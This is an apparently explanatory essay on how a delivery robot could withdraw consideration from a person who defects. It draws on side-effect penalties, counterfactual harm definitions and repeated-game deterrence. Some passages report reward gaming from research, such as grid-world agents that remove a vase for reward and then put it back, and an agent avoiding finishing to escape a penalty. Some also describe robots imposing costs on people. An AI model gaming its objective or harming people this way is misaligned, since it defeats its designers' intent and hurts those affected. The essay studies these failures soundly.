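Lowering the coefficient from 2 to 0.5 ends the help, so the other agent loses 8 points and the first gains 8. Lowering it from 0.5 to zero also ends restraint, which takes a further 90 points from the other agent and saves the first agent 1. A designer who wanted to withdraw a courtesy and chose zero would therefore take 98 points from the other agent instead of 8. Whether losing 8 points would deter anyone depends on what they gain by defecting, but taking the additional 90 clearly goes beyond withdrawing a courtesy.

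The garden example also has a middle range, in which the agent withdraws by staying off the flowers but builds no fence. Alamdari and colleagues tried only the coefficients 0, 1 and 10, but the thresholds are easy to estimate from the 20 points the owner loses per walker and the 50 points it takes to build the fence. Suppose going round takes four extra steps, at a point each. The agent will go round if its coefficient for the owner is above 0.2, since 0.2 × 20 = 4, and will trample the flowers if it is below that. The fence would also send a third agent the long way round, and the first agent cares about that agent's steps as much as its own, so building it uses 54 points in total. The fence spares the owner 20 points, so the agent will build it only if the coefficient is above 2.7. The agent therefore withdraws when the coefficient is between 0.2 and 2.7.

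A low positive coefficient produces withdrawal in these examples because restraint happens to require little of the agent and help requires a lot. The coefficient ranks acts by how much they benefit the other person relative to what the agent gives up, and it doesn't distinguish help from restraint. At the lift, the order could be reversed. A warning takes the robot a second and might save Dana's wrist, while going round her bay might take half a minute on every trip and save her a few minutes of restacking. As her coefficient fell, the robot would start driving through her boxes while it was still warning her about puddles. That may be a reasonable ranking of what matters to Dana, but a designer who wants to end help and keep restraint needs the opposite order.

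Another problem is that different agents' rewards can be on very different scales, as Alamdari and colleagues point out. A coefficient of 0.5 therefore has no fixed meaning until someone decides how many seconds of the robot's time equal one of Dana's crushed boxes.

### Counting losses and ignoring gains

Alamdari and colleagues also give an alternative that replaces V(s′) with min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the agent's starting state. The agent loses reward if the person ends up worse off than she was at the start, but gains none if she ends up better off.

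In one of their examples, several agents take turns playing with a doll, and each wants to find the doll near where that agent enters. With a coefficient of 10 and the original formula, the first agent leaves the doll closer to where most of the others enter. Under the alternative formula, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would be worse for one agent and the others' gains would add nothing to the first agent's reward.

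This looks much more like withdrawal. Once Dana had defected, the designer could leave her coefficient unchanged and switch only her term to the new form. The robot would then have no reason to do her favours, but as much reason as before to keep out of her bay.

However, Alamdari and colleagues warn that the agent's best plan might still include harm, as long as the agent does "just enough good to counterbalance" it. The formula includes only Dana's total at the end, so a robot that crushed a box worth 20 points to her and then sorted 20 points' worth of her parcels would lose nothing. Dana might well object to the exchange. And because the total is counted only when the agent finishes, an agent that has done damage may prefer never to finish. For the original formula, Alamdari and colleagues proved that the agent will finish if it is penalized for every step, later rewards count in full,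 and at least one plan is guaranteed to finish. A delivery robot that is penalized for the time it takes probably meets those conditions.

### Worse off than what?

Comparing Dana's position with her position at the start of the robot's shift causes more trouble than either of these, because she can lose things during the day for reasons that have nothing to do with the robot.

Research on side effects has looked at this problem in detail. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that receive r − β·d at each step, where r is the task reward, d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty. They compared three baselines:

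- the starting state, which is the world as it was when the agent began;
- inaction from the start, which is the world as it would be by now if the agent had never done anything;
- inaction from the present step, which is the world as it would be if the agent had done everything it did except its latest action.

They tested the baselines in small grid worlds. In one, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer while the agent crosses the restaurant on an errand. The starting-state baseline counts eating the sushi as damage, and with two of the three measures of distance, the agent took the dish off the belt. With either inaction baseline, the agent left the dish alone, because the customer would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

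In the second world, the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase departs from the baseline of inaction from the start. With most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Using inaction from the present step as the baseline removed this behaviour, because the penalty then applies to each change only once, when the agent makes it.

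Putting the vase back is very like taking down a fence. Suppose other people walk through the garden whenever nothing stops them, and the penalty counts only the owner's losses. Krakovna and colleagues did not study this case, but their definitions imply the following:

| What the robot does | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Inaction from the present step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never builds a fence | Penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
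| Lets its own fence decay | Penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
| Takes its own fence down | Penalty | No penalty | Penalty |
| Crosses the garden | Penalty | Penalty, unless earlier help offsets it | Penalty |

Using the starting state as the baseline makes withdrawal impossible, because the robot is penalized for every loss the owner suffers, whoever causes it. The formula with V(s₀) has the same problem if s₀ is the garden before anybody walked on it. With a coefficient of 10, the robot would still build the fence.

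Inaction from the start allows the robot to withdraw, but it allows too much. If the fence has kept one walker out, the robot can walk through the garden once and leave the owner as well off as she would have been without the fence. The robot can also take the fence down whenever it wants the wood.

If the baseline is inaction from the present step, removing the fence is compared with leaving it standing, so the removal is penalized. The penalty has to include later effects, because the flowers are still intact when the fence comes down. Krakovna and colleagues include them by simulating what would follow in each case if the agent then stayed idle. The results also fit McMahan's factors fairly well, because a robot may stop maintaining a fence but may not pull down one that stands by itself and is already working.

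Two years later, the same group found a serious fault in this baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the baseline now includes the broken vase and the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. The paper recommends using inaction from the start as the baseline, which gives the agent a reason to close it.

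The same problem arises with the robot's own leaks. One step after it drips water on the floor, the puddle is part of the baseline, so mopping it up or warning Dana becomes an optional favour that a withdrawn robot will skip. The robot would then be letting its own leak cause harm, and the penalty would not include that harm.

Undoing one's own work is therefore sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the task reward to distinguish the two cases, for example by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase is intact. That won't help Dana, because the designer has stopped rewarding the agent for protecting her.

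A designer could instead use both inaction baselines and penalise the robot if Dana is worse off than she would be under either one. This would penalise the robot for crossing the garden, taking the fence down or leaving its own puddle on the floor. The robot could still let a fence decay or decline to build one. Neither paper tests the combination, and it may well have faults that a grid-world test would quickly reveal.

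It also inherits the problem of defining what counts as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues observe that if a car is on a winding road, doing nothing means crashing, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but concede that such a default is hard to define for every task.

A milder form of this problem arises with the lift, where every turn the robot takes counts as a loss to Dana compared with having no robot there. The sensible default is a robot that queues like anyone else, goes round the bays and offers no extras. None of the baselines in these papers supplies that default, so someone has to choose it.

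### Formal definitions of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, make the choice of default an explicit part of the definition. Their measure takes what actually happened and asks how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken a specified default action. In symbols, the harm of action a with outcome y is

h = Σ P(y* | a, y) · max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

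where y* runs over the outcomes that the default action might have had, each with its probability given what actually happened, and U is the person's utility. The maximum with zero stops cases where the default would have been worse from cancelling cases where it would have been better.

In their medical example, half of the patients with a disease recover without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% survive. But treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without it, 10% of the total, while treatment 1 kills nobody. A comparison of averages, such as the one between V(s′) and V(s₀), would show no loss from either treatment, because both raise survival from 50% to 80%. Applied to each decision separately, the measure of Richens and colleagues should also stop the robot from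 offsetting a crushed box with a later favour, though a single act that both helps and hurts Dana would still be judged only by its net effect on her.

They also prove that the expected benefit of an action minus its expected harm equals the difference it makes to the person's expected utility. An ordinary caring coefficient therefore gives the same weight to benefit and harm. Nothing forces a designer to do that. The robot's objective could contain p × benefit − q × harm for each person, and the responses to Dana then correspond to different settings:

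| Response | Weight on benefit (p) | Weight on harm (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Consideration | Positive | Positive |
| Withdrawal | Zero, or lower than before | Positive, unchanged |
| Indifference | Zero | Zero |
| Imposed cost | Any | Negative |

Richens and colleagues keep the weight on benefit at 1 and set the weight on harm at 1 + λ, where λ is the agent's "harm aversion". An agent with positive λ will sacrifice some of the person's expected utility to reduce harm, and one with negative λ will sacrifice some to increase harm. Setting p to zero extends their idea, but it separates help from restraint more cleanly than a single coefficient can.

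Whether withholding something counts as harm then depends largely on the default. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, she has failed to benefit him rather than harmed him, and the definition gives this result as long as the default is that she keeps them. If she works in a golf shop and he has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, and keeping them harms him. Likewise, a robot that says nothing about a puddle harms Dana only if the default is that it warns her.

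*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default level of utility instead of a default action. An act harms someone if it leaves her below that level and causes this outcome rather than a better one that another act would have produced. In the paper's version of the golf story, Batman has bought clubs for Robin, his caddy, at the start of every past season. If he stops, Robin's default plausibly includes a set of clubs, and Batman plausibly harms him. For the same reason, withholding a tip may harm a waiter in the United States but not one in Europe. Like Woollard's clause about expectations, this definition can make it harmful to end help that people have come to rely on.

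The two groups have criticised each other's definitions. Beckers and colleagues object that the default action can never count as harmful. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, the doctor has surely harmed the patient, but there is no harm under a definition that takes following the guidelines as the default. Richens and colleagues reply that the right comparison for this question is between the treatment and no treatment. That is fair, but it leaves a lot of freedom to whoever sets the default. If a company made driving through the bays its robot's default action, driving through them would not count as harm.

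Their objection to the default utility is a bigger problem for anyone designing a withdrawal. Alice again keeps her golf clubs, not knowing that Eve is about to rob Bob and would have left him alone if he had been holding one. Eve's robbery must count as a harm, so the default utility has to be higher than the utility Bob ends up with. But Alice's refusal also left him below that default when a better outcome was available, so under the definition of Beckers and colleagues she harmed him too. A robot that stops protecting Dana is in Alice's position. Whenever someone else injured Dana, the robot's failure to protect her would count as harm, so withdrawing protection would be forbidden even though nobody had decided to forbid it. A default action works better here because it lets the designer decide separately what the robot owes Dana.

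On the other hand, Beckers and colleagues better handle harms that would have happened anyway. Suppose the robot crosses the garden and crushes flowers moments before someone else would have crushed them. Measured against inaction from the start, or by the simple version of counterfactual harm, the robot causes no loss. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that nobody else crushed the flowers, so the flowers would have survived if the robot had stayed off. Richens and colleagues can get the same answer by leaving out the robot's influence on what other people do, but Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues give no principled way to decide when to leave it out.

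Keeping facts fixed can also go wrong. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. One sniper shoots the soldier because no rescue comes, and another would have shot him if the officer had tried. The officer could not have saved him, yet if we keep fixed the fact that the second sniper held fire, the officer counts as having harmed him.

The result can also depend on which options the model includes. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car has eight seconds before it hits a stationary car, and its maker assumes that the driver, Bob, needs ten to take over. The car swerves into a safety fence and injures him. If the only alternative in the model is a worse crash, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him. If the model also includes alerting Bob, and he is right that he would have escaped unhurt, the car strictly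 harmed him as well. An operator who reviews the robot's decisions should therefore check whether its options included waiting for Dana to move her boxes.

Richens and colleagues proved that training the robot with penalties for bad outcomes, without counterfactuals, cannot be reliable. For a single decision, and under mild assumptions, any objective that scores only what actually happened will favour needless harm after some change in the environment, even if the agent can retrain. Harm is needless if another action would have been at least as good for the person on average and less harmful. The result covers rewards learned from human feedback and appears to cover the original caring-coefficient formula, which scores the final state. The proof does not establish how likely such an environmental change is.

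Counterfactual measures need a causal model of the situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* defines a "causal harm gap" using the agent's own internal model. For a case where a baseline decision turned out harmless, the gap is based on what the agent's model predicts would have happened under a different decision. A robot whose model is wrong about Dana could therefore score well on its own measure of harm and still hurt her.

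### A weight or a limit

Each of these objectives multiplies Dana's loss by some number, so a large enough gain will outweigh it. In the key experiment, an agent with a coefficient of 0.5 counts the other's loss of 90 points as 45. If putting the key back took the agent 46 steps out of its way, the agent would leave with the key.

Being averse to harm does not prevent this. Richens and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that manages an $80 investment for a woman who expects a return of about $100, give or take $100. The assistant can make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or it can multiply her stake by up to 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into one of $2,000. With a harm aversion (λ) of 10, it still multiplies the stake by 20. It switches to the safe trade abruptly, once λ is above about 12.

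In their dose-response model of a real drug, by contrast, a slightly lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. Weights can work very well where avoiding harm sacrifices little benefit, but they fail where causing harm yields a net gain, and a designer may not know in advance which situations those are.

The way researchers choose the weight can cause this failure. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used the highest β that still let the agent complete its task. This is reasonable for a vase in a grid world, but it would keep Dana's boxes safe only as long as the parcels could get through without hitting them.

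A hard constraint removes the trade-off by ruling out certain acts whatever the gain. The usual complaint is that constraints are inflexible, but a narrow constraint would forbid far less than a broad one and would be easier to check. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent which must always be able to restore the whole world to its starting state could never make an omelette, because it would have to break eggs. A narrower constraint could cover only damage to Dana's body and belongings, compared with what would happen if the robot left them alone.

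Even a narrow constraint has to allow for uncertainty. A robot that may not take any action with the slightest chance of hurting Dana cannot move while she is in the corridor, so the constraint needs a threshold, such as one chance in a million per trip. Below the threshold the constraint does nothing, so a robot with no other reason to be careful would take any risk up to the threshold to save a second. The objective therefore has to keep its weight on harm as well. The constraint would also stop the robot from shoving Dana's boxes aside to reach somebody who had collapsed behind them, unless the designer writes in an exception.

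## How to calculate whether withdrawal will deter

The robot must keep Dana and her boxes safe, so its responses can only be fairly mild, and Dana may not mind them. If the robot stops yielding to her, she loses a courtesy but keeps the minutes she has already gained by pushing in. Whether she ends up worse off depends largely on how often she will meet the robot again. Economists study such problems as repeated games, and a designer needs only a small part of the theory.

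### The condition

Suppose Dana has been taking turns and is thinking of pushing in once, which would gain her G. If the robot notices, it responds in every later round, and each of those rounds leaves her L worse off than taking turns would. After each round, the two meet again with probability δ. Economists usually call δ the discount factor, and *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) also interprets it as the chance that the interaction continues. If Dana cares less about next week than about today, her δ is lower than that chance.

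She can expect δ + δ² + δ³ + … further meetings, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.5 that is one more meeting, and at δ = 0.9 it is nine. If the robot notices her defection with probability q, a permanent response deters her when

G ≤ q · L · δ/(1 − δ)

Withdrawal deters pushing in only if the gain from it (G) is no larger than the loss per meeting (L), times the number of meetings still to come, times the chance that the robot notices (q). Solving for δ gives δ ≥ G/(G + qL).

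The same condition applies if Dana plans to push in every day until the robot notices. Each morning after she gets away with it, she faces the same choice as the day before, so if pushing in once isn't worthwhile, planning to do it every day isn't either.

### The lift example in minutes

We can measure Dana's payoff as the minutes she saves per day compared with using the stairs. Say she saves 5 by taking turns and 8 by pushing in. Once the robot stops yielding, she saves 2. If it holds the lift on another floor, she saves −2, meaning the stairs would have been two minutes quicker. So G is 3, and L is 3 for withdrawal and 7 for the imposed cost. These numbers are invented, but a designer could measure the real ones.

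If the robot always notices, withdrawal deters Dana when δ is at least 0.5, and the imposed cost does so when δ is at least 0.3. If it notices half the time, these thresholds rise to 0.67 and 0.46.

The difference between the two responses is small when we convert it into meetings. With certain detection, withdrawal deters anyone who expects at least one more meeting, and holding the lift deters anyone who expects at least 0.43. The harsher response is therefore necessary only for people between those two figures, such as a contractor who will probably not be back tomorrow. Dana works in the building all year, so she expects far more than one meeting. But this calculation assumes the courtesy is worth three minutes to her. If it were worth half a minute, withdrawal would deter her only if she expected at least six more meetings.

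A designer doesn't have to know Dana's δ exactly. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) points out that when players see everything the others do, they all need to know only that everyone is patient enough to clear the threshold. Doubt about this can itself cause defection. In *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2014), a player who is patient enough to cooperate may still defect first because the other player probably isn't patient enough. Dana might likewise push in if she suspects that the robot is about to stop taking turns, so the robot's operator has a reason to publish the rule.

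### If Dana can take the stairs

The figure of −2 assumes that Dana stands and waits for a lift that isn't coming. If she can take the stairs instead, she saves 0, and the robot can't hold her below that for long. The imposed cost then takes 5 minutes a day from her instead of 7:

| | Robot stops yielding | Robot holds the lift, Dana waits | Robot holds the lift, Dana takes the stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
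| Minutes Dana saves per day | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Daily loss (L) | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Threshold for δ if q = 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Threshold for δ if q = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

If she wastes one morning at the doors before she works out what the robot is doing, the threshold when detection is certain is about 0.32. The stairs don't change how well withdrawal deters her, because sharing the lift with a robot that won't yield is still two minutes quicker than climbing them. If the stairs were as quick as sharing the lift with that robot, holding the lift would deter her no better than refusing to yield.

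A colleague in a wheelchair has no such alternative, so his loss stays at 7 or more. Holding the lift therefore has its full effect as an incentive only on people who have no other way up.

### Two classic threats

The robot's two responses correspond roughly to two threats in the theory of repeated games. Economists call both threats punishments, even when the "punisher" only stops cooperating.

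The milder one goes back to Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). After anyone deviates from the agreed behaviour, the players return permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the single round, a set of choices where nobody gains by changing only their own. If the players care enough about the future, this threat can sustain any outcome they all prefer to that equilibrium. At the lift, the equilibrium is plausibly that whoever can get in first does, which is what happens when the robot stops yielding.

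Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, used the harshest threat available, which is based on a player's minimax payoff. This is the lowest payoff the others can force on her when she responds as well as she can. For Dana it is 0 if she can use the stairs and −2 if she can't. In their two-player version, the players hold each other to the minimax for a fixed number of rounds and then return to cooperation, and any deviation during those rounds restarts the count. They proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the minimax. Friedman's threat is less severe, so it sustains fewer outcomes.

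In the plain prisoner's dilemma, the two threats are the same because mutual defection is the equilibrium of a single round and defecting is also the worst thing one player can do to the other. The other player's best reply is to defect and score 1. With the usual scores, G is 5 − 3 and L is 3 − 1, so the threshold is 0.5 for either threat. The threats differ in the lift example because the robot can also make the lift useless to both of them.

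### What the robot can take away

The condition includes the size of Dana's loss but not its cause, so losing three minutes because the robot stops giving them to her deters her as much as losing three minutes because it deliberately makes her wait. Anyone who thinks withdrawal is too soft must therefore show that the loss is too small, which a designer can check by timing it. Dana must expect the loss, though, so ending the warnings without telling her doesn't count.

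A designer can increase some losses more than others. *In dubio pro reo* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2014) recounts the economist Gary Becker's 1968 argument that heavier sanctions can make up for undetected crimes. In the formula, if q falls by half, doubling L restores the deterrent. A designer can increase an imposed cost in this way almost without limit, but can't do the same with withdrawal, because the robot can take back only what it was giving. If yielding saves Dana three minutes, she can lose at most three minutes when the robot stops yielding.

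Withdrawal won't deter someone who needs nothing from the robot, whatever the value of δ. The staff who persuaded Anthropic's shopkeeper to give them a tungsten cube were in a similar position, unless they wanted to keep shopping there.

At the other extreme, suppose a man on crutches depends on the robot to hold the doors, and would lose 20 minutes a day without it. If he pushed in once to gain 3 minutes and expected nine more meetings, he would lose 180 minutes from permanent withdrawal. The threat of withdrawal deters him if δ is at least 0.13, a much lower threshold than Dana's, but his loss would be sixty times his gain. The condition sets a minimum for the loss but no maximum, so it doesn't settle the moral question of what the robot owes to someone who depends on it.

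A designer can raise L by linking favours, so that a person who defects loses more than one. *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) models groups whose members first decide whether to contribute to a joint project, then help one another in a long series of emergencies. "Shunners" contribute, then refuse help to anyone who didn't. In one of the paper's examples, contributing lowers a member's payoff by 5, giving help lowers it by 1, receiving help raises it by 2, and the emergencies continue for 20 rounds on average. By the paper's formula, the mutual aid then adds about 18 to each member's payoff, easily enough to make contributing worthwhile. The robot could likewise stop both yielding to Dana and fetching her parcels early.

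That formula doesn't include the size of the project's benefit to the group. Panchanathan and Boyd note that shunning can therefore sustain even a harmful custom, as long as each person loses less by following it than by being shut out. A robot that withdrew from staff who refused to do its owner's errands would deter refusal just as reliably.

### Whether the robot will go through with it

Dana has no reason to fear a response that the robot would rather not carry out. Withdrawal is usually credible, because a robot that stops yielding delivers its parcels sooner. But holding the lift keeps the robot on another floor while its own parcels wait. It can't undo Dana's pushing in, so a robot that cared only about today's deliveries wouldn't do it.

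Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which the punisher loses 2 in every round while the punished player can still get 0. The punisher will carry out the punishment only if backing out would bring a longer one, which someone must also have a reason to carry out, and so on. If players discount the future, this series of threats fails, because most of a very long punishment is too far away to matter. Their two-player solution therefore restarts the same fixed penalty after any deviation.

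In groups, costly punishment has a further problem, because people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better than those who do both. Panchanathan and Boyd found that withholding help avoids this problem, because a Shunner saves the cost of helping. In earlier models, occasional mistakes undermined costly punishment, since punishers had to bear the cost again after each one. In their model, mistakes favour the Shunners, who save a little each time they refuse someone. The group still loses, because the help was worth more to the person refused than it would have cost to give.

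Sasaki and Uchida (2026), in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, report that earlier theory generally found refusing help more effective than sanctions. Their own model is an exception. Its reciprocators pass on help they have received, and they both refuse help to people with bad reputations and fine them. The fines raise the average payoff if help is worth enough compared with what the helper gives up, and if a fine takes enough from its target compared with what the punisher gives up to impose it. Some sanctions do take little effort to impose, but the model's result assumes a very large population whose members never misjudge a reputation.

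The obvious remedy for a busy robot is commitment. Its designer can write the response into the code so that the robot carries it out even at a loss. Dana may still expect the owner to change the code once parcels start arriving late. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) try to limit the loss from punishing by using learning agents that punish only some of the time and scale the penalty to the severity of the defection.

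Withdrawal can also lack credibility. A considerate robot yields because it gives weight to Dana's time, and that same reason favors yielding again the next morning. Suppose refusing to yield saves the robot two minutes but delays Dana by three. With a caring coefficient of 1 for her, the robot would rather let her go first, whatever she did yesterday. It will refuse only if the rule has lowered her coefficient below two-thirds, so the rule has to keep it below that level for as long as the withdrawal should last.

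Dana could also talk her way out of it. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubted threats that hurt both sides, because after a defection both would gain by agreeing to overlook it. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0, so neither wants a long spell of mutual defection. They replace it with a penance in which the offender cooperates for some rounds while the other player defects, which gives the offender −1 and the other player 3. The injured player has no reason to waive the penance, since 3 is more than the 2 from mutual cooperation. The offender accepts it because it leads back to cooperation and cheating would only restart it.

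At the lift, this would mean the robot resumes yielding to Dana once she has let it go first a few times. She has a clear way to regain its consideration, and her apology doesn't require the robot to give up anything.

### How long to withdraw

Permanent withdrawal is far more than Dana's offence requires. At δ = 0.9, she loses an expected 27 minutes, nine times what she gained.

Suppose instead that the robot withdraws for a fixed number of days and then goes back to taking turns. With certain detection, Dana loses 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 minutes from one day of withdrawal, which is less than the 3 she gains. She loses 2.7 + 2.43 = 5.13 minutes from two days, which is enough to deter her. One day of withdrawal would fail at any δ below 1, because she loses no more tomorrow than she gains today, and tomorrow might not come. With one day of holding the lift, she would lose 6.3 minutes if she waited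 for it.

If the robot notices only half the time, two days of withdrawal are no longer enough, but three are. So forgiveness doesn't have to weaken deterrence if the withdrawal lasts long enough to cancel the expected gain from defecting. By default, AI systems may punish for longer than that. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an AI played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with people, and when the two could not chat, it often punished a defection until the end of the game.

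### False accusations

So far the robot has missed some defections but never imagined one. Now suppose that on each day when Dana takes turns properly, there is a probability f that it wrongly decides she pushed in. If withdrawal is permanent, the condition becomes

G ≤ (q − f) · L · δ / (1 − δ(1 − f))

False accusations weaken deterrence in two ways. First, pushing in now raises the chance of withdrawal only from f to q, so q − f replaces q. Second, the courtesy is worth less to Dana because she could lose it on any later day even if she does nothing wrong, so the denominator is larger.

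If δ = 0.9, q = 0.5 and the robot never accuses Dana falsely, she gains 3 minutes by pushing in and loses an expected 13.5. If the robot wrongly accuses her on one day in ten, the expected loss falls to 5.7 minutes. At one day in five it is 2.9 minutes, slightly less than she gains, so withdrawal no longer deters her.

When withdrawal is permanent, false accusations weaken deterrence more than missed defections do. The expected loss from pushing in would fall from 13.5 minutes to 10.8 if the robot missed ten more defections in every hundred, and to 5.7 if it made ten more false accusations in every hundred honest days. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) explain that in the standard economic theory of law enforcement, convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one weaken deterrence equally. That is true of a single penalty, where only the difference between q and f matters.

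A wrongly accused person bears the same loss that is meant to deter a guilty one, so strengthening the response makes each mistake worse by the same amount. At δ = 0.9, a wrongly accused colleague loses 27 minutes to permanent withdrawal, or 63 to permanent lift-holding if he waits for the lift. He would lose about 5 minutes to two days of withdrawal. But errors also weaken deterrence, which limits how short the response can be. If the robot notices half of all defections and wrongly accuses people on one honest day in ten, withdrawal must last five days to deter Dana, and an innocent person then loses 11 minutes.

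The robot could instead wait for better evidence. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) study players who agree to take each action a certain proportion of the time, but who see only the action each player takes in a given round. If Dana and the robot have agreed that each should go first about half the time, Dana going first three mornings in a row proves little. By chance, she would go first every morning in about one of every 32 five-morning stretches. The players in the model keep testing whether the record still fits the agreement, and permanently stop cooperating once it clearly doesn't.

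Slow detection makes withdrawal a weaker deterrent, because Dana keeps her gains in the meantime. If detection takes τ rounds, δ^τ must be at least the old threshold. With five days of evidence, δ must therefore be at least 0.87, instead of 0.5, for withdrawal to deter her. Capitaine and colleagues offer two tests for detecting defection. One limits the chance of ever accusing an innocent player, however long the game lasts, but its guarantees cover only opponents who deviate steadily. The other checks the record in batches and works against any pattern of cheating, but it doesn't limit the chance of a false accusation over the whole game.

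The robot needs stricter tests in a large building. To keep the chance of ever wrongly accusing anyone among 200 staff below 5%, it would have to keep the chance for each person below 0.025%. Stricter tests take longer, so the robot would also be slower to catch Dana.

Dana can also push in by mistake, for example because her hands were full and she didn't see the robot. In Panchanathan and Boyd's account, a member who failed to help because of illness or accident can regain good standing by helping somebody later. The penance at the lift would let Dana regain hers too, and the robot wouldn't have to work out whether she pushed in on purpose.

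### People the robot will not meet again

If a visitor will never return, δ is 0, and no later response can deter him, however large. Holding the lift out of spite after he has left would only delay the next person.

A known end date undermines cooperation less than theory might lead us to expect. Fudenberg and Maskin recall the classic argument about a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. Both players will defect in the last round, so they have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning leads them to defect in every earlier round. But Fudenberg and Maskin also show that a small chance of facing an opponent who will retaliate regardless can restore cooperation for most of a long game.

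A robot that follows a fixed rule is such an opponent. Suppose Dana leaves the company on Friday. She will push in that day, because the robot can't respond afterward. But pushing in on Thursday would gain her 3 minutes and leave her with 2 minutes on Friday instead of 8, so she waits her turn, and the robot loses out only on Friday.

With real strangers, the robot can use shorter rounds. A courier with three trolleys meets it three times in ten minutes, so if it yields to the first trolley and not to the second, he experiences the consequence within minutes. The robot can also take its own turn from the start with people it doesn't know. They then have little to gain by pushing in, so the robot doesn't need to deter them.

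The robots in different buildings could also share a record, so that a courier who pushes past one of them loses the courtesy of all. Reputation works this way among people. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, a review of the research, observes that reputation disciplines people by withholding action, which spares the "punisher" the burden of punishing. Sharing the record increases both the number of later meetings it affects and the amount the courier stands to lose. But if one robot makes a mistake, an innocent courier loses courtesy in every building on his round.

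## What experiments with people show about withdrawal and punishment

The calculation in minutes assumes Dana compares what she gains by pushing in with what she expects to lose. But people also get angry, take revenge and walk away, and any of these could make a response less effective than calculated. Researchers have studied this mostly by having students play games for small sums of money. In their papers, "punishment" usually means paying to make another player poorer, which is an imposed cost. Few of the experiments offer withdrawal as a separate option, so it matters what players could do when they couldn't punish.

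### Paying to punish free riders

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) begins with a case much like Dana's. During the 1979 oil crisis, American drivers who pushed into the queues at petrol stations got into fistfights, and one of them was shot dead. Someone who attacks a stranger over a place in a queue can't expect to profit from it later. Fehr and Gächter wanted to know how common this willingness to punish without gain is and how it affects cooperation.

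In one experiment, 112 students played in groups of four, and each student received 20 tokens per round. Students could keep their tokens or put them into a shared project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. Each contributed token therefore earned the group 1.6 tokens but left its contributor 0.6 tokens worse off. In one version, the round ended there. In the other, students then saw what each member had contributed and could buy points to punish one another. The first point cost the buyer one token and took away a tenth of the target's income for the round, and points became more expensive as the buyer bought more. Everyone played ten rounds of each version.

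| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group every round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Contributions jumped as soon as the students learned that punishment was possible, before anyone had used it. Actual punishment also raised contributions. In the stable groups, 89% of under-contributors gave more in the round after others punished them.

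In the first round, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. The stable groups were ahead by the fourth round and the changing groups by the ninth, and by the end they were earning about 20% and 10% more, respectively, than groups without punishment. In a second experiment, which Fehr and Gächter published in 2002, no two players met twice. Sigmund's review of this research, *Punish or perish* (2007), reports that contributions again rose steeply with punishment, but that average income was usually lower in rounds with punishment than in rounds without it.

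This is strong evidence that imposed costs can change behaviour, but it doesn't show that they work better than withdrawal, because players who couldn't punish had no way to withdraw from just one person. Suppose three members contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The free rider earns 44 tokens, and a single punishment point takes away 4.4 of them. A cooperator would have to hold back 11 tokens to reduce the free rider's earnings by the same amount, and each of the other two cooperators would also lose 4.4. The robot at the lift has a much better option because it can stop yielding to Dana and still yield to everyone else.

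### When players can defect back

In a game for two, refusing to cooperate affects only the other player. Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008), in *Winners don't punish*, had 104 students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 75% chance of another round after each one. A player who cooperated paid 1 unit to give the partner 2 units in one version and 3 in the other. A player who defected gained 1 unit and took 1 from the partner. Some students could also punish, which cost them 1 unit and took 4 from the partner. With the larger gift, a player's score for one round was:

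| Player's move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
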